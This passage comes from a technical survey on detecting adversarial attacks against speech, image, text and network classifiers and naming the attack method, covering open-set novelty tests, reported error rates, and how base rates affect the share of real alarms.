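where α is the step size and P brings the perturbation back within its limit. Only P depends on the norm. As long as the perturbation stays within the limit, P does nothing and all three versions take the same kind of step.

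Suppose a step produces the perturbation (0.03, −0.01, 0.03, −0.01), which exceeds the limit. The table shows what P would do to it under each norm, with limits chosen so that the absolute changes in each result add up to 0.06.

| Norm | What P does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Moves every value towards zero by the same amount | (0.025, −0.005, 0.025, −0.005) |
| L2 | Multiplies every value by the same factor | (0.0225, −0.0075, 0.0225, −0.0075) |
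| L∞ | Cuts off values above the limit | (0.02, −0.01, 0.02, −0.01) |

The L∞ version leaves many values at exactly the limit, which a classifier might learn to recognise. The L1 and L2 versions both shrink the whole perturbation and set no such limit on individual values. If an implementation also rescaled the perturbation for L1 as a shortcut, the L1 and L2 perturbations would have the same shape and could differ only in size.

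Villalba and colleagues expected the confusion between PGD (L∞) and iterative FGSM, because iterative FGSM is the same attack without the random starting point. It's more surprising that the classifier usually told them apart, though the settings may have helped. Iterative FGSM always ran for 1.25 ε/α steps, which is 12 or 13 steps with ε = 0.01 and α = 0.001. PGD ran for 10 to 100 steps regardless of ε, tried two to five random starts and kept the best result. If the classifier learned these differences, it could mislabel iterative FGSM from an attacker who ran it for longer.

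### Norm and size as labels

When Villalba and colleagues trained the network to identify only the norm, accuracy was 90.7%, hardly better than with nine classes. The network labelled 71.4% of L2 attacks correctly and 17.6% as L1. In a plot of the signatures, the L2 attacks formed separate CW and PGD clusters, and the PGD cluster overlapped PGD (L1). The norm is therefore a poor label here, since it puts CW and PGD (L2) in one class despite their different signatures and splits PGD attacks whose signatures overlap.

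Classifying attacks by the size of the perturbation worked better. Size was measured by the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, which compares the power of the speech with that of the perturbation. At 20 dB the speech is 100 times as powerful, and each further 10 dB multiplies this by ten. The network sorted attacks into steps of 10 dB, and most of its errors were off by a single step. For example, it put 66.9% of the 40 dB attacks in the right class and another 31.5% in a neighbouring one. The faintest attacks, at 60 dB, were harder to classify, and it classified 20.3% of them as benign. But few attacks that faint succeeded. The test had 316 at 60 dB, compared with 3,475 at 40 dB.

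The size labels also carried over better to a new task. Villalba and colleagues applied their networks to attacks on a speech transcription system instead of a speaker identification system. The recordings came from another collection, and the perturbations came from a public attack library instead of the researchers' own code. Used directly, the network for attack names was right only 5% of the time and labeled about half of the attacked recordings benign.

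They then kept the signatures but trained a new classifier on them, with 20 examples of each of five classes. Accuracy rose to 50%, compared with 20% for guessing. But the new classifier recognised only 31.2% of benign recordings and labelled nearly all the others as PGD with an L1 or L2 limit. It also labelled about 30% of the recordings from those two attacks as benign. Accuracy was 60% when benign recordings were left out of the test.

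The network that estimates perturbation size still recognised 82% of benign recordings. Its estimate was within 10 dB of the true value for more than 88% of attacks between 0 and 40 dB. A perturbation's strength probably means much the same in any recording, whereas its finer pattern depends on the target model and the attack software.

### Two follow-up studies

Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022), in *AdvEst*, tried to reduce the confusion by removing the speech first. They used a denoiser's residual, as in REDRL, to compute the signature, but trained the denoiser and the classifier separately.

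| Classifier trained on | Classifier tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked speech | Attacked speech | 92.23% |
| Estimated perturbation | Estimated perturbation | 90.79% |
| True perturbation | True perturbation | 96.26% |
| True perturbation | Estimated perturbation | 96.30% |

The best practical design trains on true perturbations, which the defender has for attacks it generates itself, and uses estimated perturbations only after training. With this design, identification accuracy was above 92% for every attack except PGD with an L1 or L2 limit. Those two were still confused with each other, though less than before, which fits the idea that their perturbations really are similar.

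The 90.79% remains puzzling. The paper attributes it to poor estimates of the perturbation, but in the last row, testing on the same kind of estimates did not lower performance.

*Unraveling Adversarial Examples against Speaker Identification* (Joshi, Thebaud and colleagues, 2024) reports 86.48% for naming the eight attacks. This figure excludes benign recordings, the easiest class, so it is not directly comparable with the 90.2% from 2021, which includes them. Weighting the 2021 results by the numbers of test recordings listed in the 2024 paper gives about 85.5% on attacks alone. In the 2024 work, Joshi and colleagues also left out the denoiser to compare two classifier designs without its influence.

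The second design, ECAPA-TDNN, reached 84.79% accuracy. It raised accuracy on PGD (L2) from 42.1% to 54.0%, but lowered it on PGD (L1) from 91.7% to 74.4%. It seems to have moved the boundary between the two overlapping classes instead of separating them better.

The 2024 paper adds the source model as another label. Joshi and colleagues call it the victim model because in their tests it is also the target. With four possible models, accuracy was 72.28%. The classifier identified the correct model for 92.0% of attacks on an ECAPA-TDNN model, but for 54.7% to 81.1% of those on three variants of ResNet34, which it often confused with one another. If the three variants counted as one family, accuracy would be about 97%. As in Yao and colleagues' tests on images, perturbations made using related models are hard to tell apart.

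### Why a closed-set classifier misnames a new attack

All these classifiers divide a total probability of 1 among the classes they know, and return the class with the highest probability. They therefore assign an input from an unknown attack to one of the known classes. *Face-trace* (2026) describes the same problem in classifiers that try to identify which AI generator produced an image of a face. These may attribute images from new generators to known ones.

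The simplest remedy is a rejection threshold. In *IncreFA* (2026), which also deals with image generators, the classifier labels an input "unseen" if its highest class probability is below a threshold τ chosen on held-out data. Training includes stand-ins for unknown generators, and the loss penalises any class probability above τ for these stand-ins. With τ = 0.7, a stand-in whose highest probability is 0.9 adds 0.2 to the loss, and one whose highest is 0.6 adds nothing.

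However, a new attack can still be classified with high confidence. In the earlier example with attacks A and B, feature 2 has a mean of 2 under A and −2 under B, with a standard deviation of 1. A new attack that produces the value 0 gets a probability of 50% for each, so the threshold rejects it. But a new attack that produces the value 8 gets a probability of almost exactly 100% for A, higher than a typical input from A gets. This happens because the classifier only compares A with B, and 8 is much farther from B's mean, even though only about two in a billion inputs from A would be that far from A's mean.

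The opposite error happens when two known classes overlap. Suppose the classifier assigns a recording probabilities of 0.45 for PGD (L1), 0.42 for PGD (L2) and 0.13 for everything else. With τ = 0.7 it would output "unknown", although the total probability for PGD is 0.87. Adding up the probabilities within each family before applying the threshold would avoid this.

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, gives two further reasons why a confidence threshold is not enough. Unknown inputs can differ from known ones in so many ways that a classifier can't learn them all. Adversarial images can also get high confidence scores even when they belong to no known class. An attacker who knows about the second stage might use this to make it name the wrong attack method.

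### Testing for novelty with a likelihood ratio

A better test measures how well the input fits each known attack in absolute terms. *Proto-LeakNet* (2025) does this for generators of face images by fitting a probability density to the embeddings of known generators and rejecting images that fall outside it. Such a test would catch the value 8 in the example above.

Villalba and colleagues use a likelihood ratio. Their statistical model, called PLDA, assumes that each attack has a typical signature, that individual signatures vary around it, and that the typical signatures of different attacks follow a distribution of their own. For a new recording and each known attack i, it calculates

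Rᵢ = P(signatures | same attack) / P(signatures | different attacks),

which compares the new signature with the stored examples of attack i. The novelty score is −log of the average of these ratios over all known attacks. If three known attacks have ratios of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.03, the average is 0.05 and the score is 3.0, so the attack is probably new. If one ratio is 60 instead of 0.10, the average is about 20 and the score is −3.0, so the attack is probably a known one.

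The method's weak point is the distribution of typical signatures. To test the method, Villalba and colleagues left all three versions of CW out of training. This left only benign speech and five attacks, all gradient-sign methods, for training PLDA to model how attacks differ. These data provide little evidence about what an unrelated attack would look like.

### How well novelty tests work

The next table gives the equal error rates for deciding whether a recording contains an unknown attack, with CW as the unknown. An error means calling a known class unknown or an unknown attack known. *AdvEst* repeated the 2021 test with a new baseline and with its denoiser, which was also trained without CW.

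| Method | Every input is an attack | Benign inputs included |
|---|---|---|
| Villalba and colleagues | 19% | 37.3% |
| AdvEst, attacked speech | 21.36% | 42.86% |
| AdvEst, true perturbation | 17.04% | 39.43% |
| AdvEst, trained on the true and tested on the estimated perturbation | 9.06% | 37.99% |

The figures in the middle column assume a perfect detector, since no benign recording reaches the novelty test. When benign recordings are included as a known class, the lowest error rates are around 37% to 38%, not far from the 50% of random guessing, and the denoiser did not improve on the 2021 results. Signatures of unknown attacks are easy to confuse with those of benign speech. In a real pipeline, the only benign inputs to reach the second stage would be those the detector flags by mistake, so the stage's error rate would probably lie between the two columns.

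The 9.06% is odd because the estimated perturbation did better than the true one. The paper's tentative explanation is that the denoiser handles unfamiliar perturbations badly, and its errors make unknown attacks stand out. If so, training the denoiser on more kinds of attacks could improve its reconstruction but make new attack methods harder to recognize.

An error rate of 9% can still produce many false discoveries. If 50 of 1,000 flagged recordings came from a new attack, the test would detect about 45 of them but also wrongly label about 86 of the other 950 as unknown. Only about a third of its "unknown" labels would be correct.

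Even when two attacks are correctly labelled "unknown", an investigator can't tell from the labels whether they are the same attack. Villalba and colleagues tested this separately by comparing pairs of recordings. The equal error rate was 12.6% for attacks in the training data but 41.5% for the CW attacks left out. They conclude that the signatures need training on a wider range of attacks. The denoiser in *AdvEst* reduced the error rate for unknown attacks from 36.5% to 29.0%, which is still too high to link individual recordings with any confidence.

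The 2024 speech paper also left out one attack at a time, but only to test detection. It never tested its classifier for attack names on an attack missing from the classifier's list.

### Open-set work in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers on naming attack methods still mostly use closed-set classifiers. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* warns that its 0.97 accuracy does not cover unseen methods and leaves them to future work, as Nicholson and Emanuele did in 2023. Much of the recent open-set research concerns image generators rather than attack methods. The problem is similar because a classifier has to recognise faint traces of the program that produced an image. However, generators create whole images and may leave stronger traces than a small perturbation does.

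*Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) randomly divides 27 image generators into 17 known and 10 unseen ones, in five different ways. A classifier for the known generators had a closed-set accuracy of 95.8%. To detect unseen generators, the method measures how clearly the top class leads the others. It averaged 0.875 on a measure that reaches 1 only if the classifier names every known generator correctly and accepts no image from an unseen one. The score varied with which generators were left out, reaching 0.918 in the best of the five divisions.

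Rejection worked worst for fine-tuned variants of known generators, which the classifier confidently attributed to a related generator. Attack methods would probably cause a similar problem. A classifier trained on PGD but not AutoPGD may well label AutoPGD examples as PGD with high confidence, and no confidence threshold would reject them.

That answer is a mistake only if the labels name exact methods, in which case an investigator could overlook a new tool. If the labels name families, a defender could reasonably use a response prepared for PGD. Family labels therefore make new variants less of a problem, but an attack built on a new principle still needs an "unknown" answer. The CW tests come closest to that case, because all the training attacks followed the sign of the gradient and CW does not.

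## Reported error rates and how they combine

Researchers measure these systems in different ways, so the table below converts their results to common measures where the published figures allow. Detection accuracy is the average of the share of clean inputs that the system accepts and the share of adversarial inputs that it flags. Unlike plain accuracy, it doesn't depend on how many inputs of each kind the test contained. "n/r" means not reported, and a dash means the system doesn't attempt the task.

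| System | Year | Data | Attacks | Detection accuracy | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Identification accuracy | Same attacks in training and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REDRL | 2021 | CIFAR-10 | 5 | at least 96.8% | 0% | at most 6.4% | 93.6% | Yes |
| REDRL | 2021 | Tiny ImageNet | 5 | at least 89.7% | 0.3% | at most 20.2% | 79.8% | Yes |
| Villalba and colleagues | 2021 | Speech | 8 | 98.7% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 82.7% | Yes |
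| DeClaW | 2021 | CIFAR-10 | 11 | 94.5% | 7% | 4% | 93.5% (six groups) | Yes |
| TCAB baseline | 2022 | Text | 11 | 91.7% | n/r | n/r | 66.7% (clean class included) | Yes |
| ReLATE+ | 2025 | Time series | 7 | 86.2% | 23.8% | 3.8% | 88.7% (two groups) | Yes |
| AR-NIDS | 2026 | Network traffic | 8 | n/r | at most 4% | at least 3% | 97% | Yes |
| AMDS | 2026 | Network traffic | 7 | n/r (AUC 0.942) | 10% (target) | 86–98% (three attacks) | 7 of 7 attacks (two groups) | Yes |
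| AD² | 2026 | Simulated driving | 3 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | Yes |
| Steganalysis (SRM) | 2018 | ImageNet | 4 | 89.5–97.7% | 2.4–11.9% | 2.2–9.1% | – | Yes |
| FeatureLens | 2025 | Images | 4 | 99.5–99.9% | n/r | n/r | – | Yes |
| FeatureLens, trained on PGD, tested on CW | 2025 | Images | 1 | 91.6% | n/r | n/r | – | No |
| NeuroTrace, PGD only | 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 94.8% | 1% | 9.5% | – | Yes |
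| AdvScan | 2026 | Images and spoken commands | 3 | near 100% | 0% | 40 inputs in all | – | No attacks in training |
| Nicholson and Emanuele (JPEG) | 2023 | Photographs | 5 | – | – | – | 85.1% (17 classes) | Yes |
| Dotter and colleagues | 2021 | CIFAR-10 | 3 | – | – | – | 70–78% | Yes |

Some of these entries are inferred from other results. Souri and colleagues report the share of each class that REDRL classifies correctly, but not how it classifies the rest. On CIFAR-10, it classifies an average of 93.6% of attacked images correctly, so it misclassifies at most 6.4% as clean.

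Asthana and colleagues report only the average detection accuracy across clean and attacked texts, 91.7%. The false-positive and false-negative rates therefore add up to 16.6%, but they could be 8.3% each or 2% and 14.6%.

AR-NIDS does not report a separate false-positive rate either, but its other results imply an upper limit. Its first stage has an average recall of 0.98 over normal, ordinary attack and adversarial records, so the error rates of the three classes add up to at most 0.075, allowing for rounding. ZOO records that pass as normal account for about 0.034 of this, which leaves at most about 4% for normal records.

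ReLATE+ evaluates whole datasets, so the table uses the share of individual recordings that it flags. Its average false-positive rate of 23.8% comes mostly from its failure on BasicMotions.

### Typical ranges and why they are hard to compare

Apart from AMDS and the BasicMotions failure, false-positive rates range from 0% to about 12%, and most false-negative rates are below 10%. Identification accuracy varies more, from 67% to 100%, and can vary a lot even within one collection. For attacks on RoBERTa, the best classifier in *TCAB* labelled 80.4% of climate-change tweets correctly but only 56.7% of Wikipedia comments.

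The number and similarity of the labels explain part of this variation. AD² has to separate blur, ghost objects and coloured strips, which differ from each other more than the three versions of PGD that Villalba and colleagues' classifier has to separate. DeClaW's 93.5% would be lower if its labels kept CW and DeepFool apart.

The researchers also selected their test attacks differently. Villalba and colleagues kept only successful attacks, whereas Souri and colleagues' test included many patches that hadn't fooled the target model. Manohar-Alers and colleagues left out about 8,000 attacks, or 7.3%, because the computation didn't finish in time. If the omitted attacks were mostly slow optimisation attacks, the rest may not be representative.

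Clean inputs also differ between tests. Villalba and colleagues trained their classifier on attacks against speaker identification and also tested it on speaker verification, which decides whether two recordings come from the same person. The new test used a different collection of speech. The false-positive rate rose from 1.2% to 5.9%, while overall accuracy fell only from 90.2% to 84.6%. A defender who looked only at overall accuracy could underestimate the increase in false alarms.

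Every detector can trade false alarms against missed attacks. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* reports results for A²D, a detector that attacks each input and measures how hard it is to change the model's answer. On CIFAR-10, the version that attacks with BIM wrongly flagged 13.4% of clean images and missed 6.0% of attacked ones. The version that uses a decision-based attack, which needs only the model's labels, wrongly flagged 3.6% and missed 22.5%, including nearly half of the images attacked with FGSM. Which version is better depends on how common attacks are and how much harm each kind of error does.

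### Combining the two stages

For an attack method k, the share of inputs that the whole pipeline names correctly is

P(flagged and named k | k) = P(flagged | k) × P(named k | k, flagged).

The invented confusion matrix in the opening section, with 100 inputs from each attack, gives these results:

| Attack | Flagged | Named correctly, if flagged | Flagged and named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95% | 94.7% | 90% |
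| PGD | 95% | 84.2% | 80% |
| CW | 80% | 95.0% | 76% |

The identifier does best on CW, but the pipeline does worst on it because the detector misses a fifth of the CW inputs.

AR-NIDS has the same problem with ZOO. Its second stage has a recall of 1.00 on ZOO, but that test included the 27% of ZOO records that the first stage passes as normal. The full pipeline can therefore identify at most 73% of ZOO records (0.73 × 1.00). About 6,900 of the 25,653 ZOO records in the test would never reach the second stage.

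For the other seven methods, the first stage labels almost no records as normal, so the pipeline can identify the attack method for at most 93% to 100% of their records. The upper limit averages about 94% across all eight methods, compared with the reported 97%. The true figure could be lower, because the first stage may label some adversarial records as ordinary attacks.

Multiplying the two published accuracies reliably gives the pipeline's accuracy only if the second was measured on flagged inputs alone. Suppose instead that a detector flags 90% of attacked inputs, and an identifier tested on all attacked inputs names the attack correctly for 90% of them. The pipeline then names the attack correctly for 90% of attacked inputs if both stages fail on the same inputs, 81% (the product) if their errors are independent, and only 80% if they never fail on the same input.

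In practice the errors probably overlap, since a faint perturbation makes both tasks harder. At 20 dB, Villalba and colleagues' network for estimating perturbation size labelled 0.2% of attacked recordings as benign and put 84.3% in the right size class. For the much fainter attacks at 60 dB, it labelled 20.3% as benign and put 26.9% in the right class.

Splitting the rate this way also shows which stage to improve. For PGD with an L2 limit, Villalba and colleagues' classifier flags 98.8% of recordings but correctly identifies the attack in only 43.2% of those, so a better detector would hardly help. For ZOO in AR-NIDS, a better identifier would make no difference.

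### How many alarms are real

An alarm can be real or false, and the proportion depends on how common attacks are. Let π be the share of inputs that are adversarial, d the share of those that the detector flags, and f the false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are real is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

DeClaW flags 96% of adversarial images and 7% of clean ones. If half of the inputs are adversarial, about 93% of the images it flags are adversarial. If only one input in a thousand is adversarial, that share falls to 1.4%, because among a million inputs DeClaW would flag 960 of the 1,000 adversarial ones and 69,930 of the 999,000 clean ones.

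Nearly 99 of every 100 inputs reaching a closed-set second stage would then be clean, and it would give each of them an attack name. Even if it identified every adversarial input correctly, only 1.4% of the names it gave would be correct.

The next table shows how much a lower false-positive rate would help if the detector still flagged 96% of attacks.

| Share of inputs that are adversarial | 7% false positives | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives |
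|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 93% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 60% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 12% | 49% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.4% | 9% | 49% |

When one input in a thousand is adversarial, the false-positive rate must be no higher than about 0.1% for at least half of the alarms to be real. Few of the tests behind the comparative table are large enough to confirm such a low rate. A defender who raises the threshold to reach it will usually miss more attacks, so the figures in the last two columns are better than a defender should expect in practice.

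DeClaW's error rates are also somewhat uncertain. An appendix gives its best detection accuracy as 90.8%, which can't be an average of its accuracies on clean and adversarial images because it is lower than both.

Most tests contain far more attacks than real traffic would. DeClaW's had 29,790 attacked images and 18,000 clean ones, and about 96% of the alarms in such a test would be real. *TCAB* balanced its classes by repeating examples from the smaller ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), which covers models that process images and text, half of the test images are adversarial and the detector's target false-positive rate is 2%. At that rate, a detector that caught every attack would have a precision of 98% in this test, but only about 5% if one image in a thousand were adversarial.

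A detector that misses more attacks can therefore have a higher share of correct alarms. If one image in a thousand is adversarial, 0.7% of alarms from the BIM version of A²D would be correct, compared with 2.1% from the decision-based version.

False alarms can also do direct harm if the next step changes the input. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* tries to restore the correct label by attacking the flagged input again. Doing this to a clean image can create a new adversarial one. If the BIM version of A²D flags the inputs and one image in a thousand is adversarial, the method would attack about 142 clean images for each adversarial image it received.

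#### False alarms can favour one name

The identifier may give false alarms some attack names more often than others. In the speaker-identification test, Villalba and colleagues' classifier labelled 1.1% of benign recordings as one of the three versions of CW and about 0.1% as any other attack. In the speaker-verification test, the shares were 5.7% and 0.3%.

Suppose the speaker-identification rates hold for a million recordings, of which 1,000 are adversarial, with equal numbers from all eight attacks. The classifier would label about 365 genuine CW recordings as CW, but also about 11,000 benign ones. Only about 3% of the CW labels would be correct, even if labels that name the wrong version of CW count as correct. An analyst who counted the labels would greatly overestimate the number of CW attacks.

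The analyst could correct for this by running the pipeline on recordings known to be clean and subtracting the expected number of false labels. This works only if the false-positive rate is stable. If it rose from 1.2% to 5.9%, as it did between the two tests, the correction would be far too small.

### The effect of a reject option

A second stage with a reject option can decline to name an attack. If the pipeline then treats the input as clean, the false-positive rate falls from f to f(1 − r), where r is the share of false alarms that the second stage rejects. The share of attacks detected also falls, from d to d(1 − s), where s is the share of detected attacks that the second stage rejects.

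Suppose that DeClaW passed its alarms to such a stage, which rejected 80% of the clean inputs and 10% of the adversarial ones. With a million inputs and 1,000 attacks, the results would be:

| | Clean inputs | Adversarial inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the first stage | 69,930 | 960 |
| Rejected by the second stage | 55,944 | 96 |
| Given an attack name | 13,986 | 864 |

The false-positive rate would fall from 7% to 1.4%, while the false-negative rate would rise from 4% to 13.6%. The share of alarms that are real would rise from 1.4% to 5.8%, a large improvement, but most of the inputs given an attack name would still be clean.

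A defender can also make the first stage more sensitive and rely on the second to remove the extra false alarms. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) proposes this for query-based attacks, which send many similar inputs to the target model. The first stage looks for series of similar queries, with a threshold low enough to miss few attacks. The second stage examines how the model's class probabilities change over each series and filters out the harmless series.

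Based on the A²D results, the second stage would have to reject 73% of the BIM version's false alarms to lower the false-positive rate to the decision-based version's 3.6%. The combination would still catch more attacks than the decision-based version if the second stage wrongly rejected less than about 17% of the attacks that reached it.

Treating rejected inputs as clean is risky if the reject option is meant to find new attacks. An open-set classifier's "unknown" label means only that the input doesn't resemble the known attacks, which can also be true of a clean input. If the pipeline in the table labelled its rejected inputs "unknown" instead of clearing them, it would give that label to 55,944 clean inputs. An investigator looking for a few inputs from a new attack would have to search through all of them.

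The reject option also leaves some known attacks unnamed. On attacked recordings only, Villalba and colleagues' novelty test had an equal error rate of 19%. At the threshold that gives this rate, the test would flag 81% of unknown attacks as new, but also 19% of known ones. Even with a perfect detector and no other naming errors, the pipeline could then name at most 81% of known attacks.

Adding a separate "clean" answer to the second stage would let it distinguish false alarms from new attacks. This distinction is probably difficult, because the novelty test did much worse when it included benign recordings.

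### What an evaluation should report

Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception*, note that many detectors remain vulnerable to adaptive attackers, whereas most of the rates in the comparative table come from fixed attacks. Even for fixed attacks, a defender can't predict a pipeline's performance without three kinds of results:

- **The false-positive rate at the working threshold.** An AUC doesn't provide this, and neither does accuracy on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. Setting the threshold on separate clean data, as in the *Sparse Autoencoders* test, is good practice, but the rate on the test data may differ from the target. If half of the test inputs are clean, a reader can calculate it from precision p and recall d as d(1 − p)/p. A recall of 90% and a precision of 95%, for example, imply a false-positive rate of 4.7%,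 more than twice a 2% target.
- **An end-to-end confusion matrix that includes clean inputs.** The second stage should receive exactly what the first stage flags. The matrix then shows which attacks the detector misses, which ones the identifier confuses, and which names clean inputs receive. Counts are more useful than rounded percentages. In Villalba and colleagues' matrix, 0.0% of benign recordings are labelled FGSM, but anything below 0.05% would round to that, which could still mean nearly 500 false labels per million benign recordings.
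- **Results on attacks held out of training.** These should be separate from the matched results, as in the generalisation tests by Yang and colleagues, who left out every case in which the training and test attacks were the same. For a pipeline, the results should also show what name a held-out attack receives, or how often the second stage rejects it. A test on clean and attacked inputs from a new source would show whether the false-positive rate holds outside the original data.

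A defender who has the full confusion matrix can recalculate the results for any expected mix of traffic by multiplying each row by the number of inputs of that kind. The defender still has to estimate how many attacks to expect, and a detector whose alarms are mostly false helps little with that estimate.
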